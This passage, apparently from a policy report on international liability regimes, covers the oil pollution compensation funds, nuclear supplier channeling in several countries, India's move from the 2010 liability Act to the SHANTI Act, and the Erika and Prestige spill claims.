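At 2024 volumes, the 1992 Fund's 170.1 million SDR comes to about 0.12 SDR per ton of oil, or roughly 2 US cents a barrel. The Supplementary Fund has fewer members, so its 197 million SDR comes to about 0.22 SDR per ton. A refinery that received 10 million tons in a country belonging to both funds would pay about 3.4 million SDR in total.

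### The payment record

The Funds had dealt with 159 incidents by early 2025, according to Interspill's *IOPC Funds*, a profile for a spill-response conference. Between 1978 and the end of 2025, they paid £823 million in compensation, or roughly £5 million per incident. The Prestige spill accounted for £107 million. No spill has needed the Supplementary Fund, the top layer of compensation.

The cost of most spills falls within the shipowner's share. Shipowners had borne 86 per cent of the cost of claims at a 2016 review, according to the association of their main insurers. The voluntary cost-sharing agreements between the shipping and oil industries call for a correction if either side bears more than 60 per cent. No correction followed because claims from one large spill were still open. The next review covers the ten years to February 2026.

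Some victims are paid much faster than others. The Princess Empress spill produced 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry, and 36,873 of them had received a payment within three years, which is fast for so many small claims. After the Marine Honour collision, the Fund paid only £18,406 in the first six months but £18 million in 2025. Victims of the Terranova, which sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, had filed 41,516 claims by the end of 2025, and the Fund expected to begin distributing compensation in Bataan, one of the affected provinces, in early 2026.

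Court cases cause the longest delays. The Bow Jubail, a ship that can carry both oil and chemicals, spilled fuel oil in Rotterdam in 2018. Litigation followed over whether it still had oil cargo residues on board, which determines whether the treaty applies to such a ship. More than seven years after the spill, experts had assessed 20 of the 44 claims filed. Greek courts are still hearing appeals over the Agia Zoni II, which sank in 2017. Even without arguments about fault, parties can dispute whether the treaty applies and what each loss is worth.

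### Tankers with doubtful insurance

Since 2022, sanctions on Russian oil have pushed more of the trade onto the so-called shadow fleet of old tankers with unclear owners and doubtful insurance. Many of the mutual insurers that normally provide the first layer of compensation can no longer cover ships carrying Russian crude as they once did. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) estimates the fleet at between 600 and 1,100 vessels. It also reports that an IMO database listed some 520 ships of all kinds as falsely flagged. In January 2026, tugs had to assist two shadow fleet tankers in the Mediterranean carrying 48,000 and 116,000 cubic metres of crude.

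The operators of these ships exploit weaknesses in the certificate system. The system relies on the state of registry to check the insurer, but a ship under a false flag has no real registry. Port checks miss tankers that pass a member state's coast without stopping at its ports. Even in port, an inspector may struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar insurer could pay.

The 1992 Fund can pay even when the first layer is missing, as it did after the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. The barge had no insurer, and investigators still have not established who owned it. Angola arrested the tug Solo Creed, which was linked to the case, but the tug escaped. By the end of 2025, the Fund had paid £4.9 million, even though Trinidad and Tobago received no contributing oil in 2024.

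The Fund protects victims when a shipowner has no insurance, but the companies that receive oil bear the cost, even though they did nothing wrong. If the 50,000-ton tanker were uninsured and its owner had disappeared, the 1992 Fund would pay the full 203 million SDR. Victims would still receive 50.75 per cent of their claims, while the levy on oil receivers would rise from about 0.12 to 0.14 SDR per ton.

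Governments have responded mainly by trying to improve the checks. In 2024 the IMO issued guidelines on which insurers' certificates to accept, and European port inspectors have run a trial campaign on the certificates, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates*. In November 2025 Türkiye asked members of the Funds to share lists of reliable insurers. Several supported the idea, but others thought the existing rules were enough or preferred to leave the matter to the IMO.

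Better checks would not help if the spill resulted from war. The IOPC Funds warn that attacks on tankers are spreading beyond the usual war zones. If a court treated such an attack as an act of war, neither the owner nor the Funds would owe the victims anything.

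## Making one party liable: the case for channeling and its critics

A drafter must first decide whether victims may sue everyone who contributed to an accident or only one party. The nuclear treaties shield suppliers more completely than the oil treaties do, so most of the debate has been about reactors.

Suppose a manufacturer worth €50 million sells a reactor operator a €2 million valve with a bad weld. The valve sticks, radiation escapes, and the neighbours suffer €600 million of damage. The operator has €700 million of insurance.

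### Who pays for a faulty valve

Under ordinary tort law, the neighbours could sue the operator, the manufacturer and perhaps the plant's designer, and would usually have to show which of them was at fault. If a court blamed only the manufacturer, the neighbours could collect the €50 million it owns plus whatever its insurance paid.

Suppose a valve sticks at a nuclear plant and the resulting accident causes €600 million in damage. Under the legal channeling of the Paris Convention, the victims sue the operator, and the court need not determine why the valve stuck. The operator's insurer pays the €600 million, and a suit against the valve's manufacturer fails. The operator can recover from the manufacturer only if their contract provides for it, and Thomas and Heffron (2012), in *Third Party Nuclear Liability*, point out that a supplier can refuse such a clause or limit it to the value of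 the contract. Under that limit, the manufacturer of a valve supplied under a €2 million contract would pay €2 million, and the operator's side would bear the other €598 million. Even if a welder had sabotaged the valve, the operator could pursue only the welder, not his employer.

In the United States, which uses economic channeling, the neighbours could also sue the manufacturer and might win, but the operator's insurer would still pay the whole €600 million. If the nuclear regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a category Congress added in 1966, the operator loses its usual tort defences, so its liability is in effect strict. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, report that after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a single law firm represented the plant's operator, designer and builder. The three companies had little reason to blame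 each other because the same insurance protected them all.

So the operator's insurer pays nearly everything in both systems. Under the American rule, the neighbours can also sue the manufacturer and may get a court to find that it was careless, but the manufacturer risks no more of its own money. This is also true for larger accidents, because the Price-Anderson Act caps the total that all the defendants can owe. Much of the criticism of legal channeling therefore also applies to economic channeling.

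### The case for a single defendant

The simplest argument for channeling is that victims do not have to work out who was responsible, a point the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, stresses in *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. If every company that contributed to an accident can be liable, each has a reason to blame the others and prolong the case until engineers establish what happened, which can take years. Making only the operator liable leaves the parties little to argue about except what each claimant lost and whether radiation caused it.

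The insurance argument is less obvious and probably stronger. Insurers limit how much they will stake on any one reactor. Suppose their combined limit is €1 billion. The operator wants €700 million of cover, and twenty suppliers each want €100 million in case a court blames them, for a total of €2.7 billion. If insurers cut every policy in proportion, the operator is left with about €260 million, and most of the rest sits in policies that will probably never pay, because a court is unlikely to blame more than a few suppliers. Channeling puts all the available cover into the policy that is certain to be needed if there is an accident.

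Suppliers also have to be willing to sell, and none can build the risk of a €600 million judgment into the price of a €2 million valve. Thomas and Heffron think British suppliers are overexposed even with channeling, because they could still face claims from countries outside the treaties and because the treaties do not cover some activities, such as fusion plants. Thomas was a lawyer at AMEC, a nuclear supplier that helped to fund the paper, so this is the industry's view. It has some support from India, where Heffron says uncertainty over a law that exposes suppliers to liability deterred foreign investors.

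Finally, channeling raises the question of who can prevent an accident. The trade association argues that, unlike someone buying a television, an operator takes part in building the plant over four or five years. It can test the valve, reject it, or shut the reactor down when the valve starts to stick. Abraham recounts that the 1959 Harvard report, which helped establish legal channeling, responded to fears of careless suppliers by predicting that operators would buy only from companies with the best reputation for safety.

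### Would suppliers take less care?

Ameye (2010), in *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, calls channeling an "oddity" that departs from the basics of tort law, and asks whether it should still apply when bad design or construction caused the accident. Faure and Vanden Borre ask whether everyone who creates the risk, including suppliers, bears the costs it imposes on others. Vanden Borre had already called channeling an "inadequate legal construction" in the title of a 1999 paper. Hinteregger (2006) states the worry most directly in *The New Austrian Act on Third Party Liability for Nuclear Damage*, writing that releasing suppliers from liability may lead them to take less care.

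None of these critics shows that immune suppliers have built worse parts. Ameye consulted operators and builders, but too few replied for her to draw statistical conclusions. The critics' argument rests on incentives, so suppliers' other incentives matter too.

Recourse clauses in contracts are the obvious substitute, but a clause limited to €2 million makes the valve manufacturer responsible for only a third of one per cent of the damage. A large reactor vendor with few competitors can probably refuse recourse entirely. Tort law would not have made the manufacturer bear the full cost either, because the company has only €50 million to lose, a twelfth of the damage. Beyond that it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what a court might order. Channeling therefore weakens the incentives of big suppliers, which design the reactors, much more than those of small ones.

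Reputation helps only if buyers can learn who was at fault and have good reason to be choosy. Under legal channeling no court needs to decide fault, so buyers have to rely on accident investigators. An operator has a powerful reason to choose carefully because it could lose its plant, but it can insure the plant too, and a cap on its liability weakens its interest in the harm done to everyone else.

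Licensing looks like the best of the substitutes because it applies before anything goes wrong. For example, the 1998 nuclear act of Slovakia, a member of the Vienna Convention, required the regulator's authorisation for the design, manufacture, import, assembly, testing and repair of selected equipment, according to a study printed with Hinteregger's article. Inspectors could check tests on that equipment and order corrections. Such a regime can catch a bad weld before it causes damage, while a liability claim comes only afterwards. But inspectors look for the faults they know about, whereas a manufacturer facing liability has a reason to act on what it alone knows. Losing that incentive is a modest loss for valves and welds, which engineers understand well, but it would be a serious one for a new technology whose makers know far more about it than any regulator.

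### Do victims lose anyone worth suing?

The argument that victims need not find the culprit justifies making the operator strictly liable, but it does not by itself justify shielding anyone else from liability. If victims could sue the operator without proving fault, and could also sue the manufacturer, they could ignore the second option. Exclusivity does keep the operator's insurer from bringing suppliers into the case and slowing it down, but this benefit is smaller than the trade association claims.

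The objection has most force for accidents somewhat larger than the operator's cover. If an accident causes €600 million of damage and there is €700 million of insurance, victims lose nothing. If it causes €2 billion of damage, the Paris and Brussels treaties leave them €500 million short. The valve manufacturer could cover a tenth of that shortfall before going bankrupt, while a big reactor vendor might cover all of it. Suppliers hardly matter in the worst accidents. A 1992 study for the German economics ministry put the cost of a severe meltdown in Germany at up to about €5.5 trillion, and no company could pay a noticeable share of that.

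Suppliers can help compensate victims without being sued. A 2007 American statute requires nuclear suppliers to help pay the United States' contribution to the international fund created by the Convention on Supplementary Compensation. They do so through a retrospective premium, which is due only after an accident. Careful suppliers pay as well as careless ones, so the premium does little for safety, but it makes the industry's customers and suppliers share the cost.

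### Does the insurance require exclusivity?

The American experience suggests that it does not. The calculation with twenty suppliers assumed that each would buy its own policy. If one policy covers everyone who might be liable, insurers commit their money only once, and American insurers have worked this way since 1957. Suppliers would still want extra insurance of their own for damage above the insured sum, unless their liability was capped or a government indemnified them. Joint cover also needs cooperation across borders, because a foreign court may award more than the policy provides. On the insurance argument, then, suppliers need joint cover and some limit on their exposure, and legal channeling is only one way to provide both.

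Ameye also asks whether a rule made for an "embryonic" industry still suits a mature one. Governments have accepted that the industry's maturity justifies changing the rules for operators. In 1975, Congress began to replace public money in the American scheme with payments by reactor owners, after its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reasoned that the industry could now bear the burden itself. In the same year, West Germany made its operators insure for far more than before because nuclear power had become a normal business. Neither government concluded that suppliers should lose their protection, and the German reform extended it.

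A reasonable defence of this is that insurance remained scarce even after the industry matured. The higher liability amounts that the Paris members agreed in 2004 were still not in force in 2008, which Faure and Vanden Borre attribute partly to operators apparently being unable to find cover for €700 million. But a shortage of insurance calls for joint cover, and the American scheme shows that joint cover does not require exclusive liability.

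### Germany gives way

West Germany first used economic channeling. Under the nuclear statute that took effect in January 1960, an operator was liable for up to DM 500 million per accident. It had to cover at most DM 120 million of this itself, and the state indemnified the rest. A reservation to the Paris Convention allowed Germany to keep this system.

In the mid-1970s the government decided not to use the reservation. Its explanation of the bill, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 7/2183*, records the objection that legal channeling gives suppliers an indefensible privilege and sets an undesirable precedent for other industries. The government did not try to refute this. It replied that, however justified such concerns might be, every Western industrial state except the United States had adopted the rule. Germany had also failed to obtain the same reservation to a separate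 convention on nuclear ships, so it would have needed one rule for reactors at sea and another for reactors on land. Using the reservation could also isolate German companies and leave people near the borders less well protected. These are good reasons to adopt a rule that other countries already follow, but they are not evidence that those countries were right to adopt it.

The government softened the change in several ways. It doubled the cap to DM 1 billion and expected operators and their insurers to cover the first half. It kept operators liable even for accidents caused by war or natural disaster. Because operators had so much more at stake, it also expected them to insist on recourse clauses, which would eventually spread the burden among everyone who had contributed to an accident.

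Germany later demanded much more of operators. By 2011 it had removed the liability cap for most accidents and required €2.5 billion of financial security, according to *Die Haftung für Reaktorunglücke in Deutschland* (2011), a paper by the Bundestag's research service. Insurance supplied only about the first €256 million. The operators' parent companies guaranteed the rest for one another, each up to a fixed share. These guarantees partly make up for victims' inability to sue suppliers, because wealthy electricity companies back the compensation.

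Germany withdrew its reservation in December 2021, according to the Verdragenbank's *Protocol to amend the Convention on Third Party Liability*. Greece, which has no nuclear power plants, had confirmed its own reservation two weeks earlier.

### Austria stays out

Austria has never operated a nuclear power plant. Its voters rejected the one at Zwentendorf in a 1978 referendum, and the government is mainly concerned about reactors in neighbouring countries, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). Austria has suppliers to protect and many potential victims, but its only nuclear operators are those of a few research reactors.

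Austria's 1964 nuclear liability law used legal channeling and applied only to installations on Austrian soil. After Chernobyl, Austrians noticed that it covered their three small research reactors, while claims over large foreign reactors fell under fault-based liability and the rules on disputes between neighbouring landowners. According to Hinteregger, parliament responded in 1995 by telling the government to abolish legal channeling at home and not to submit the Paris Convention for ratification until its members had done the same. Austria also considered the Convention on Supplementary Compensation but rejected it because that treaty also requires channeling.

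The resulting statute, which took effect in 1999, is in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Federal Act on Civil Liability for Damage Caused by Radioactivity* (1998). The operator is strictly liable without a cap, and victims may also sue anyone else who is liable under ordinary law. Section 16 gives suppliers a conditional defence. A court dismisses the claim against a supplier that can prove three things:

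- victims can expect a judgment against the operator within a reasonable time;
- they will be able to enforce it;
- enough money is available to pay it.

If this turns out to be wrong, victims can reopen the case against the supplier. In the faulty-valve example, the neighbours would get their €600 million from the operator's insurer and the manufacturer would pay nothing. If the operator were insolvent and uninsured, the neighbours could claim the manufacturer's €50 million.

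The Act also deals with operators that have few assets. "Operator" includes anyone authorised to run the plant and able to take its profits, and Hinteregger explains that this lets victims claim against a parent company that has left the risk with an underfunded subsidiary. After a large accident, this may help victims more than the right to sue a valve manufacturer.

Victims outside Austria, however, can use Austrian law against an Austrian supplier only as far as their own national law would allow a similar claim. If an Austrian valve failed in a German reactor, victims in Austria could sue the manufacturer but victims in Germany could not. Hinteregger writes that the legislature wanted to protect Austrian companies, which would be among the very few nuclear suppliers in the world not protected by channeling.

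Hinteregger concedes that the conditional defence reduces duplicate insurance without eliminating it, since a supplier must still allow for the possibility that the operator cannot pay. Paris Convention members, which reserve claims for the courts of the country where the accident happened, may also refuse to enforce an Austrian judgment. According to the Austrian environment ministry's *Nuclear liability*, Austria is still campaigning for its approach and "can hardly count on allies".

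### When exclusive liability is defensible

The case for making the operator exclusively liable is strongest when the operator controls the hazard after the supplier delivers the product. It is much weaker when the supplier keeps control, as an AI developer usually does when customers use its model online.

The operator must also be able to pay for most plausible accidents, out of its own assets or through its insurance and the layers above. Otherwise the suppliers' immunity comes at the victims' expense. A drafter who doubts that the money will be there can borrow the Austrian test, which protects suppliers only while the operator can be sued and can pay. This may be the better default for a new treaty if insurers will sell joint cover for the remaining risk. But a drafter who needs many states to join quickly has a reason to prefer full immunity, because suppliers can rely on it everywhere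 without assessing each operator's finances.

Something must also replace the incentive to take care that suppliers lose when liability is channeled to the operator. For a mature technology, inspection by a competent regulator may be enough. Where regulators understand the product poorly, the treaty should require a minimum level of recourse against negligent suppliers, set high enough to be a significant financial loss for them, instead of letting the party with more bargaining power decide the amount.

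A case for immunity that is sound now may not remain so. Article 22 of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's consolidated Paris text requires members to consult every five years on common problems and to consider, in particular, whether to raise the liability amounts. It does not specifically require them to consider whether suppliers still need protection, but a new treaty could add that question to the consultations.

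## India's supplier recourse law, 2010 to 2025

From 2010 to 2025, Indian law let a nuclear operator recover compensation from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident. India had a growing nuclear programme and wanted to buy foreign reactors, so its law is the closest thing to a real test of how suppliers respond when a statute exposes them to liability. Austria let victims sue suppliers, but its law was a weaker test because the country had no power reactors and hardly any suppliers to deter.

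### Bhopal and the 2010 Act

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. American courts sent the victims' claims back to India, and in 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, which many survivors thought far too little. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted former executives of the Indian firm and gave them two-year sentences.

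Parliament was considering a nuclear liability bill that summer. A 2008 agreement with the United States had reopened nuclear trade, and suppliers wanted protection from liability before they sold anything. After the Bhopal verdict, few politicians wanted to defend a law under which a foreign company could cause a disaster and pay nothing. The Wire (2025) reports that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, joined the left in resisting American demands to weaken the bill.

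The comparison with Bhopal was imperfect, since Union Carbide was the operator's parent company and not just a supplier. Austria's rule on parent companies would have fitted Bhopal better. But India still had a good reason to want recourse. The 2010 Act applied only to plants that the Indian government owned or controlled, so if a foreign manufacturer's bad weld caused an accident and the operator had no recourse, Indian taxpayers would bear the loss.

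### The two disputed provisions

Most of India's *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, 2010* followed the international model. It made the operator of a power reactor strictly liable for up to ₹15 billion, or about $180 million. The government owed the rest, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights (SDR).

Section 17 gave the operator recourse in three situations. Two came from the conventions and applied when a written contract provided for recourse or when an individual had intended to cause the damage. Section 17(b) added accidents resulting from an act of a supplier or its employee, including the supply of equipment with "patent or latent defects or sub-standard services". Under this ground, the operator needed no recourse clause in its contract and did not have to show that the supplier had been negligent. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), which India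 signed five weeks after the Act became law, allows recourse only on the other two grounds, so suppliers and many lawyers thought section 17(b) was incompatible with it.

Section 46 stated that the Act applied "in addition to, and not in derogation of, any other law". It also preserved any other proceedings against the operator. Victims might therefore seek damages in tort above the cap, which would defeat its purpose. The section neither mentioned suits against suppliers nor ruled them out.

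Under section 17 of the 2010 Act, an operator could recover from its suppliers only compensation that it had paid under the Act, so the most it could claim from all of them together was ₹1,500 crore. A claim of that size would bankrupt a valve manufacturer, but a company selling reactors for billions of dollars could survive it and could in principle insure against it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright therefore overstates the effect of section 17 when it writes that the Act exposed suppliers to "open ended liability". The open-ended risk came from section 46, because nobody could predict how an Indian court would interpret it.

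### Three attempts to reassure suppliers

In November 2011 the government issued rules under the Act. Rule 24 required recourse clauses to cover at least the operator's liability or the value of the contract, whichever was less. A manufacturer that sold a valve for ₹20 crore could therefore limit its exposure to ₹20 crore. The clause had to last for the operator's initial licence or the product liability period, whichever was longer.

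The rule referred only to contracts under section 17(a), so it was unclear whether the limit also applied to claims under section 17(b). A ministry also cannot use subordinate rules to take away a right that Parliament has granted. The limit was a sensible compromise, but India should have put it in the statute.

The second attempt came in early 2015, when the foreign ministry published answers to frequently asked questions about the Act. The ministry argued that section 17 allowed operators to seek recourse but did not require them to, and that section 46 applied only to operators. President Barack Obama announced a "breakthrough understanding" with India. The ministry's reading of section 46 was plausible, but its answers did not bind any court, and The Wire reports that American suppliers remained dissatisfied.

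Indian insurers then set up a pool to cover both operators and suppliers, with ₹1,500 crore of capacity, the same amount as the operator's cap. *Back in Play*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the pool attracted little interest, largely because companies worried about the cost and the liability they would still carry. Their concern was reasonable. In the United States, suppliers have both joint insurance and a limit on their total liability. The Indian pool provided insurance without such a limit, so a supplier could still face a tort judgment larger than the ₹1,500 crore the pool could cover.

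India ratified the CSC in 2016 without changing either provision.

### Did liability stop the reactors?

The French planned to build six large reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, and the American supplier Westinghouse was to provide six at Kovvada, on the east coast. Neither project had started construction when Parliament replaced the 2010 Act. Russia, meanwhile, completed two reactors at Kudankulam, in the far south, and began building four more.

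CSIS calls the liability law the "toughest impediment" to nuclear commerce in India. ThePrint's *More power, less blame* (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that suppliers' fears were one of the main reasons private companies stayed away. These accounts fit the American case well, because a private company answers to shareholders and its lawyers would have had trouble approving a contract whose worst outcome they could not calculate.

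The usual explanation for the Russian projects is that Rosatom, the supplier, belongs to the Russian state and can carry risks that a private company cannot. The first two reactors were also covered by an agreement much older than the Act. But the French state controlled the suppliers for Jaitapur too, and they built nothing there. If state backing explains how Russia coped with the liability law, the law alone cannot explain why the French projects stalled. Jaitapur also faced long arguments over the price of its electricity, and farmers and fishermen opposed the use of their land and coast.

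Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after huge cost overruns on reactors in the United States, where the Price-Anderson Act limited its liability. The Kovvada plant would therefore have been late even if India's liability law had not deterred suppliers.

Price may be the largest obstacle. According to CSIS, recent Indian auctions for solar power with storage brought prices of ₹3.1 to ₹3.5 per kilowatt-hour, while India's Central Electricity Authority puts nuclear power at over ₹6. Reactors also take many years to build, so lenders wait a long time to be repaid. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, lists liability alongside missed targets, delays and the lack of a wider system to push expansion.

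India's state operator kept building reactors under the 2010 Act, and brought three 700-megawatt units of Indian design into operation between 2023 and 2025, years behind schedule. The Act covered their suppliers as well, so exposure to recourse did not make reactor parts impossible to buy.

Liability alone was probably enough to keep private American vendors from signing, but removing it earlier would probably not have produced many American or French reactors. The companies also had a reason to emphasise liability, since a government can repeal a statute much more easily than it can make nuclear power cheap. Fifteen years under the law produced no evidence on whether suppliers take more care when they can be held liable, because no accident ever brought section 17(b) into use and the vendors most worried about it built nothing in India whose quality could be compared.

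### What the SHANTI Act changed

The president of India approved the replacement for the 2010 law on 20 December 2025. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (Gazette of India, 2025), known as the SHANTI Act, repeals both that law and the 1962 Atomic Energy Act. It lets private Indian companies own and operate reactors for the first time, though companies incorporated abroad still cannot.

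Section 16 removes recourse for defective equipment or services and keeps only the two grounds that the CSC allows: an express term in a written contract and an individual's intent to cause nuclear damage.

The new Act also drops section 46 of the 2010 Act, which preserved other proceedings against the operator, and no provision now does so. This change matters more than section 81, to which The Wire attributes the end of tort claims. Section 81 bars civil courts from any matter that the Act's own claims bodies can decide, but the 2010 Act already excluded them from such matters. Parliament also removed a sentence under which compensation paid for nuclear damage did not reduce the operator's liability under other laws.

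The operator's cap now depends on the size of the reactor, measured by the heat it produces.

| Thermal power of reactor | Cap under the 2010 Act (₹ crore) | Cap under the SHANTI Act (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Above 1,500 and up to 3,600 MW | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Above 750 and up to 1,500 MW | 1,500 | 750 |
| Above 150 and up to 750 MW | 1,500 | 300 |
| From 10 and up to 150 MW | 1,500 | 100 |

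Only the largest reactors, such as those planned for Jaitapur, have a higher liability cap than before. India is developing a small 200-megawatt (electric) reactor, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI)* (2025), the government's briefing on the bill. A plant of that size produces roughly 600 megawatts of heat, so its operator's cap would fall from ₹1,500 crore to ₹300 crore, or about $36 million.

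The government must still pay for damage above the operator's cap, up to the same overall limit of 300 million SDR. Within that limit, a lower cap costs taxpayers more but leaves victims no worse off. Above it, the Act only permits the government to "take additional measures", including requesting CSC funds. The 2010 Act would have financed a Nuclear Liability Fund through a levy on operators. The new Act keeps the fund as an option but omits the levy.

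Section 83 lets the government lower the caps by notification, for example for reactors with better safety features. Under the 2010 Act, the government could only raise them.

The 2010 Act covered damage only within India and its jurisdiction (Toppo 2025, *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*). Section 53 of the new law also allows claims for damage in a foreign state that either has no nuclear installations or belongs to one of the liability conventions. A victim in Nepal could therefore claim, but one in Pakistan could not, because Pakistan has reactors and has joined none of the conventions.

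### The argument over repeal

Supporters say the Act brings India into line with the rest of the world and removes an obstacle to investment. The government wants to raise nuclear capacity from 8.78 to 100 gigawatts by 2047 and doubts that state companies can do this alone. Norton Rose Fulbright expects the new recourse rule to encourage private and foreign suppliers.

India's reform matches the Paris and Vienna conventions on who is liable but not on how much operators pay, although CSIS describes the new caps as aligned with both. The top cap, about $360 million, is less than half the €700 million that the revised Paris Convention normally requires. CSIS supports the reform but warns that the caps may be inadequate after a catastrophic accident and recommends a dedicated liability fund.

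Critics see the change as a concession to American companies during difficult trade talks. The Wire argues that the government put it in a much larger atomic energy law to make it less visible. Manish Tewari, an opposition member of parliament, objected to letting profit-seeking companies into an "ultra hazardous" activity while limiting their liability and the courts' power to help victims.

Tewari's objection is strongest against the combined effect of the new rules. Under the 2010 Act, the operator was the state, which could at least try to recover money from a careless supplier. Now the operator may be a private company with a low cap, its supplier may owe nothing, and the public pays most of the compensation up to the overall limit. Operators can still negotiate recourse clauses, but large reactor vendors can probably refuse them. India could have met the CSC's recourse requirements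 without lowering the caps on smaller reactors.

A group of professors, scientists and others, led by the former civil servant E A S Sarma, has challenged the caps on operators' liability in the Supreme Court, arguing that they violate constitutional rights (Mishra 2026, *SC asks govt to clarify on compensation in case of nuclear accidents*). On 17 August 2026 the court asked the government whether the Act prevents judges from awarding fair compensation. The government could lose, because in a 1987 case over another gas leak the same court declared companies in hazardous industries absolutely liable and said that larger companies should pay more. If the court holds that judges can exceed the caps, operators will again face a liability that they cannot calculate.

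### What suppliers have done since

Suppliers have shown interest, but there is little sign yet of firm orders. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences because it was still drafting the rules (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). It published the drafts on 14 August. Under them, experts would review the operators' liability caps every five years, and operators would have to keep financial security in place until all spent fuel has left the storage pool (Jacob, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards*, 2026).

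American companies sent a delegation to India earlier in the year. In August the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group, was preparing a joint response to the draft rules, according to The New Indian Express's *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). It had briefed companies on licensing and project structure as well as liability, so the repeal had not settled all their questions.

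World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reports that, under the draft rules, India would license a foreign reactor design only if the regulator in its country of origin had approved it and a plant of that design was already operating somewhere. The large reactors planned for Jaitapur and Kovvada meet both conditions, but many of the small modular reactors that American companies hope to sell do not.

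In September 2026, before the rules were final, Rosatom offered India more large reactors and small modular ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia's Rosatom offers advanced reactors to support India's 100 GW nuclear goal* (2026). Rosatom had managed to build under the old law, so private American vendors would provide a better test of the repeal. If they sign contracts once the rules are final, that will greatly strengthen the case that liability held them back. Price and financing will be the more likely reasons if they still hesitate.

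## The Erika and Prestige spills: claims outside the channel

India's recourse law has never been used after an accident, but two shipwrecks have tested how well channeling holds when the available compensation doesn't cover the claims. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, and the Prestige off Galicia, in north-west Spain, in November 2002. Both carried heavy fuel oil, which is sticky and slow to break down. Claims after each wreck far exceeded what the oil treaties provided, so claimants sought compensation from companies that might have been able to pay more, including some that the Civil Liability Convention protects.

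### What the treaties paid

The limits at the time were about a third lower than today's. A shipowner's cap was 3 million SDR for the first 5,000 gross tons and 420 SDR for each further ton. The Erika measured 19,666 tons and the Prestige 42,820:

Erika: 3,000,000 + (14,666 × 420) = 9,159,720 SDR

Prestige: 3,000,000 + (37,820 × 420) = 18,884,400 SDR

The 1992 Fund brought the total for each spill to 135 million SDR. The euro values differ because the exchange rate moved.

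| | Erika | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | about 20,000 tonnes | about 63,200 tonnes |
| Shipowner's cap | €12.8 million | €22.8 million |
| Limit including the 1992 Fund | €184.8 million | €171.5 million |
| Share of accepted losses paid | 100% from April 2003 | 15.22% |

Claims against the money the Erika's owner had set aside totalled €484 million, according to IOPC Funds (2020). The Fund at first paid only part of each accepted loss. Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments* reports that it raised the share from 60 to 80 per cent once tax records clarified the many small claims from the tourist industry. The Fund paid in full from April 2003, a little over three years after the wreck, according to the IOPC Funds' *2009 Incident Report* (2009).

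Full payment was possible because the two largest claimants, the French government and the oil company Total, agreed to wait until everyone else had received their money. Both had spent heavily on the clean-up, and the Erika had been carrying Total's cargo. The insurer and the Fund eventually paid about €130 million on some 5,900 claims.

Victims of the Prestige spill fared much worse than those of the Erika. In 2003 the Fund limited payments to 15 per cent of losses, which it called a temporary measure. France's environment minister condemned the decision on television as premature, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*. The final level is 15.22 per cent, according to the IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025). Some private claimants in France received 30 per cent because their government again agreed to have its own claim paid last. The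 Fund paid its last large instalment, €27.2 million, to a Spanish court in April 2019, more than 16 years after the wreck.

The percentage also depends on who values the losses. Spain's public insurance consortium put the state's own loss at €811 million. Its magazine, Consorseguros, reports that the Spanish courts preferred this figure to those of the Fund's experts and the court's own appraisers. When the money is limited, a high valuation of one claimant's losses reduces the other claimants' shares.

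### How French courts reached Total

France prosecuted people and companies involved in the Erika's last voyage, and the victims attached their civil claims to the criminal case. On 25 September 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal matters, upheld four convictions. Gard, a marine insurer, lists the defendants as Total, which the court treated as the ship's de facto charterer; the Italian classification society RINA; and the managers of the companies that owned and ran the ship. A classification society is a private body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet its standards of construction and maintenance.

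Article III(4) of the Civil Liability Convention was the obstacle to making Total and RINA pay. It protects charterers and people who perform services for the ship unless they cause the damage intentionally or recklessly.

In March 2010 the Paris appeal court had dismissed the civil claims against Total on this ground. According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the appeal court thought Total had too little information to stop the ship from sailing. It found that Total had been negligent in vetting, the checks an oil company makes before it hires a tanker, but had not been aware that pollution was probable. The Cour de cassation annulled this part of the judgment and held that Total qualified for protection but had lost it by being reckless. It accepted that Article III(4) could also cover a classification society, but held that RINA had lost its protection for the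 same reason.

The court's advocate-general had argued that Total was not liable at all, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Erika* (2012). One difficulty was that French criminal courts' jurisdiction was doubtful, because the ship had sunk outside French territorial waters.

Total had already paid €171 million by then, and RINA €30 million. Their combined €201 million exceeded the treaties' limit of €184.8 million. Most of the money went to the French state, which had agreed to collect from the Fund only after other claimants. The courts also awarded compensation for harm to nature itself, which the convention does not cover. French legislators later added this kind of claim to the Civil Code (Delebecque, 2020, in *Marine Pollution*).

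### Spilled oil as waste

Mesquer, a seaside commune in western France, also tried to avoid the channeling rules. It used waste law instead of the oil treaties to sue two Total companies for the cost of cleaning its coast. Under an EU directive, the producer or a previous holder of waste must pay for its disposal.

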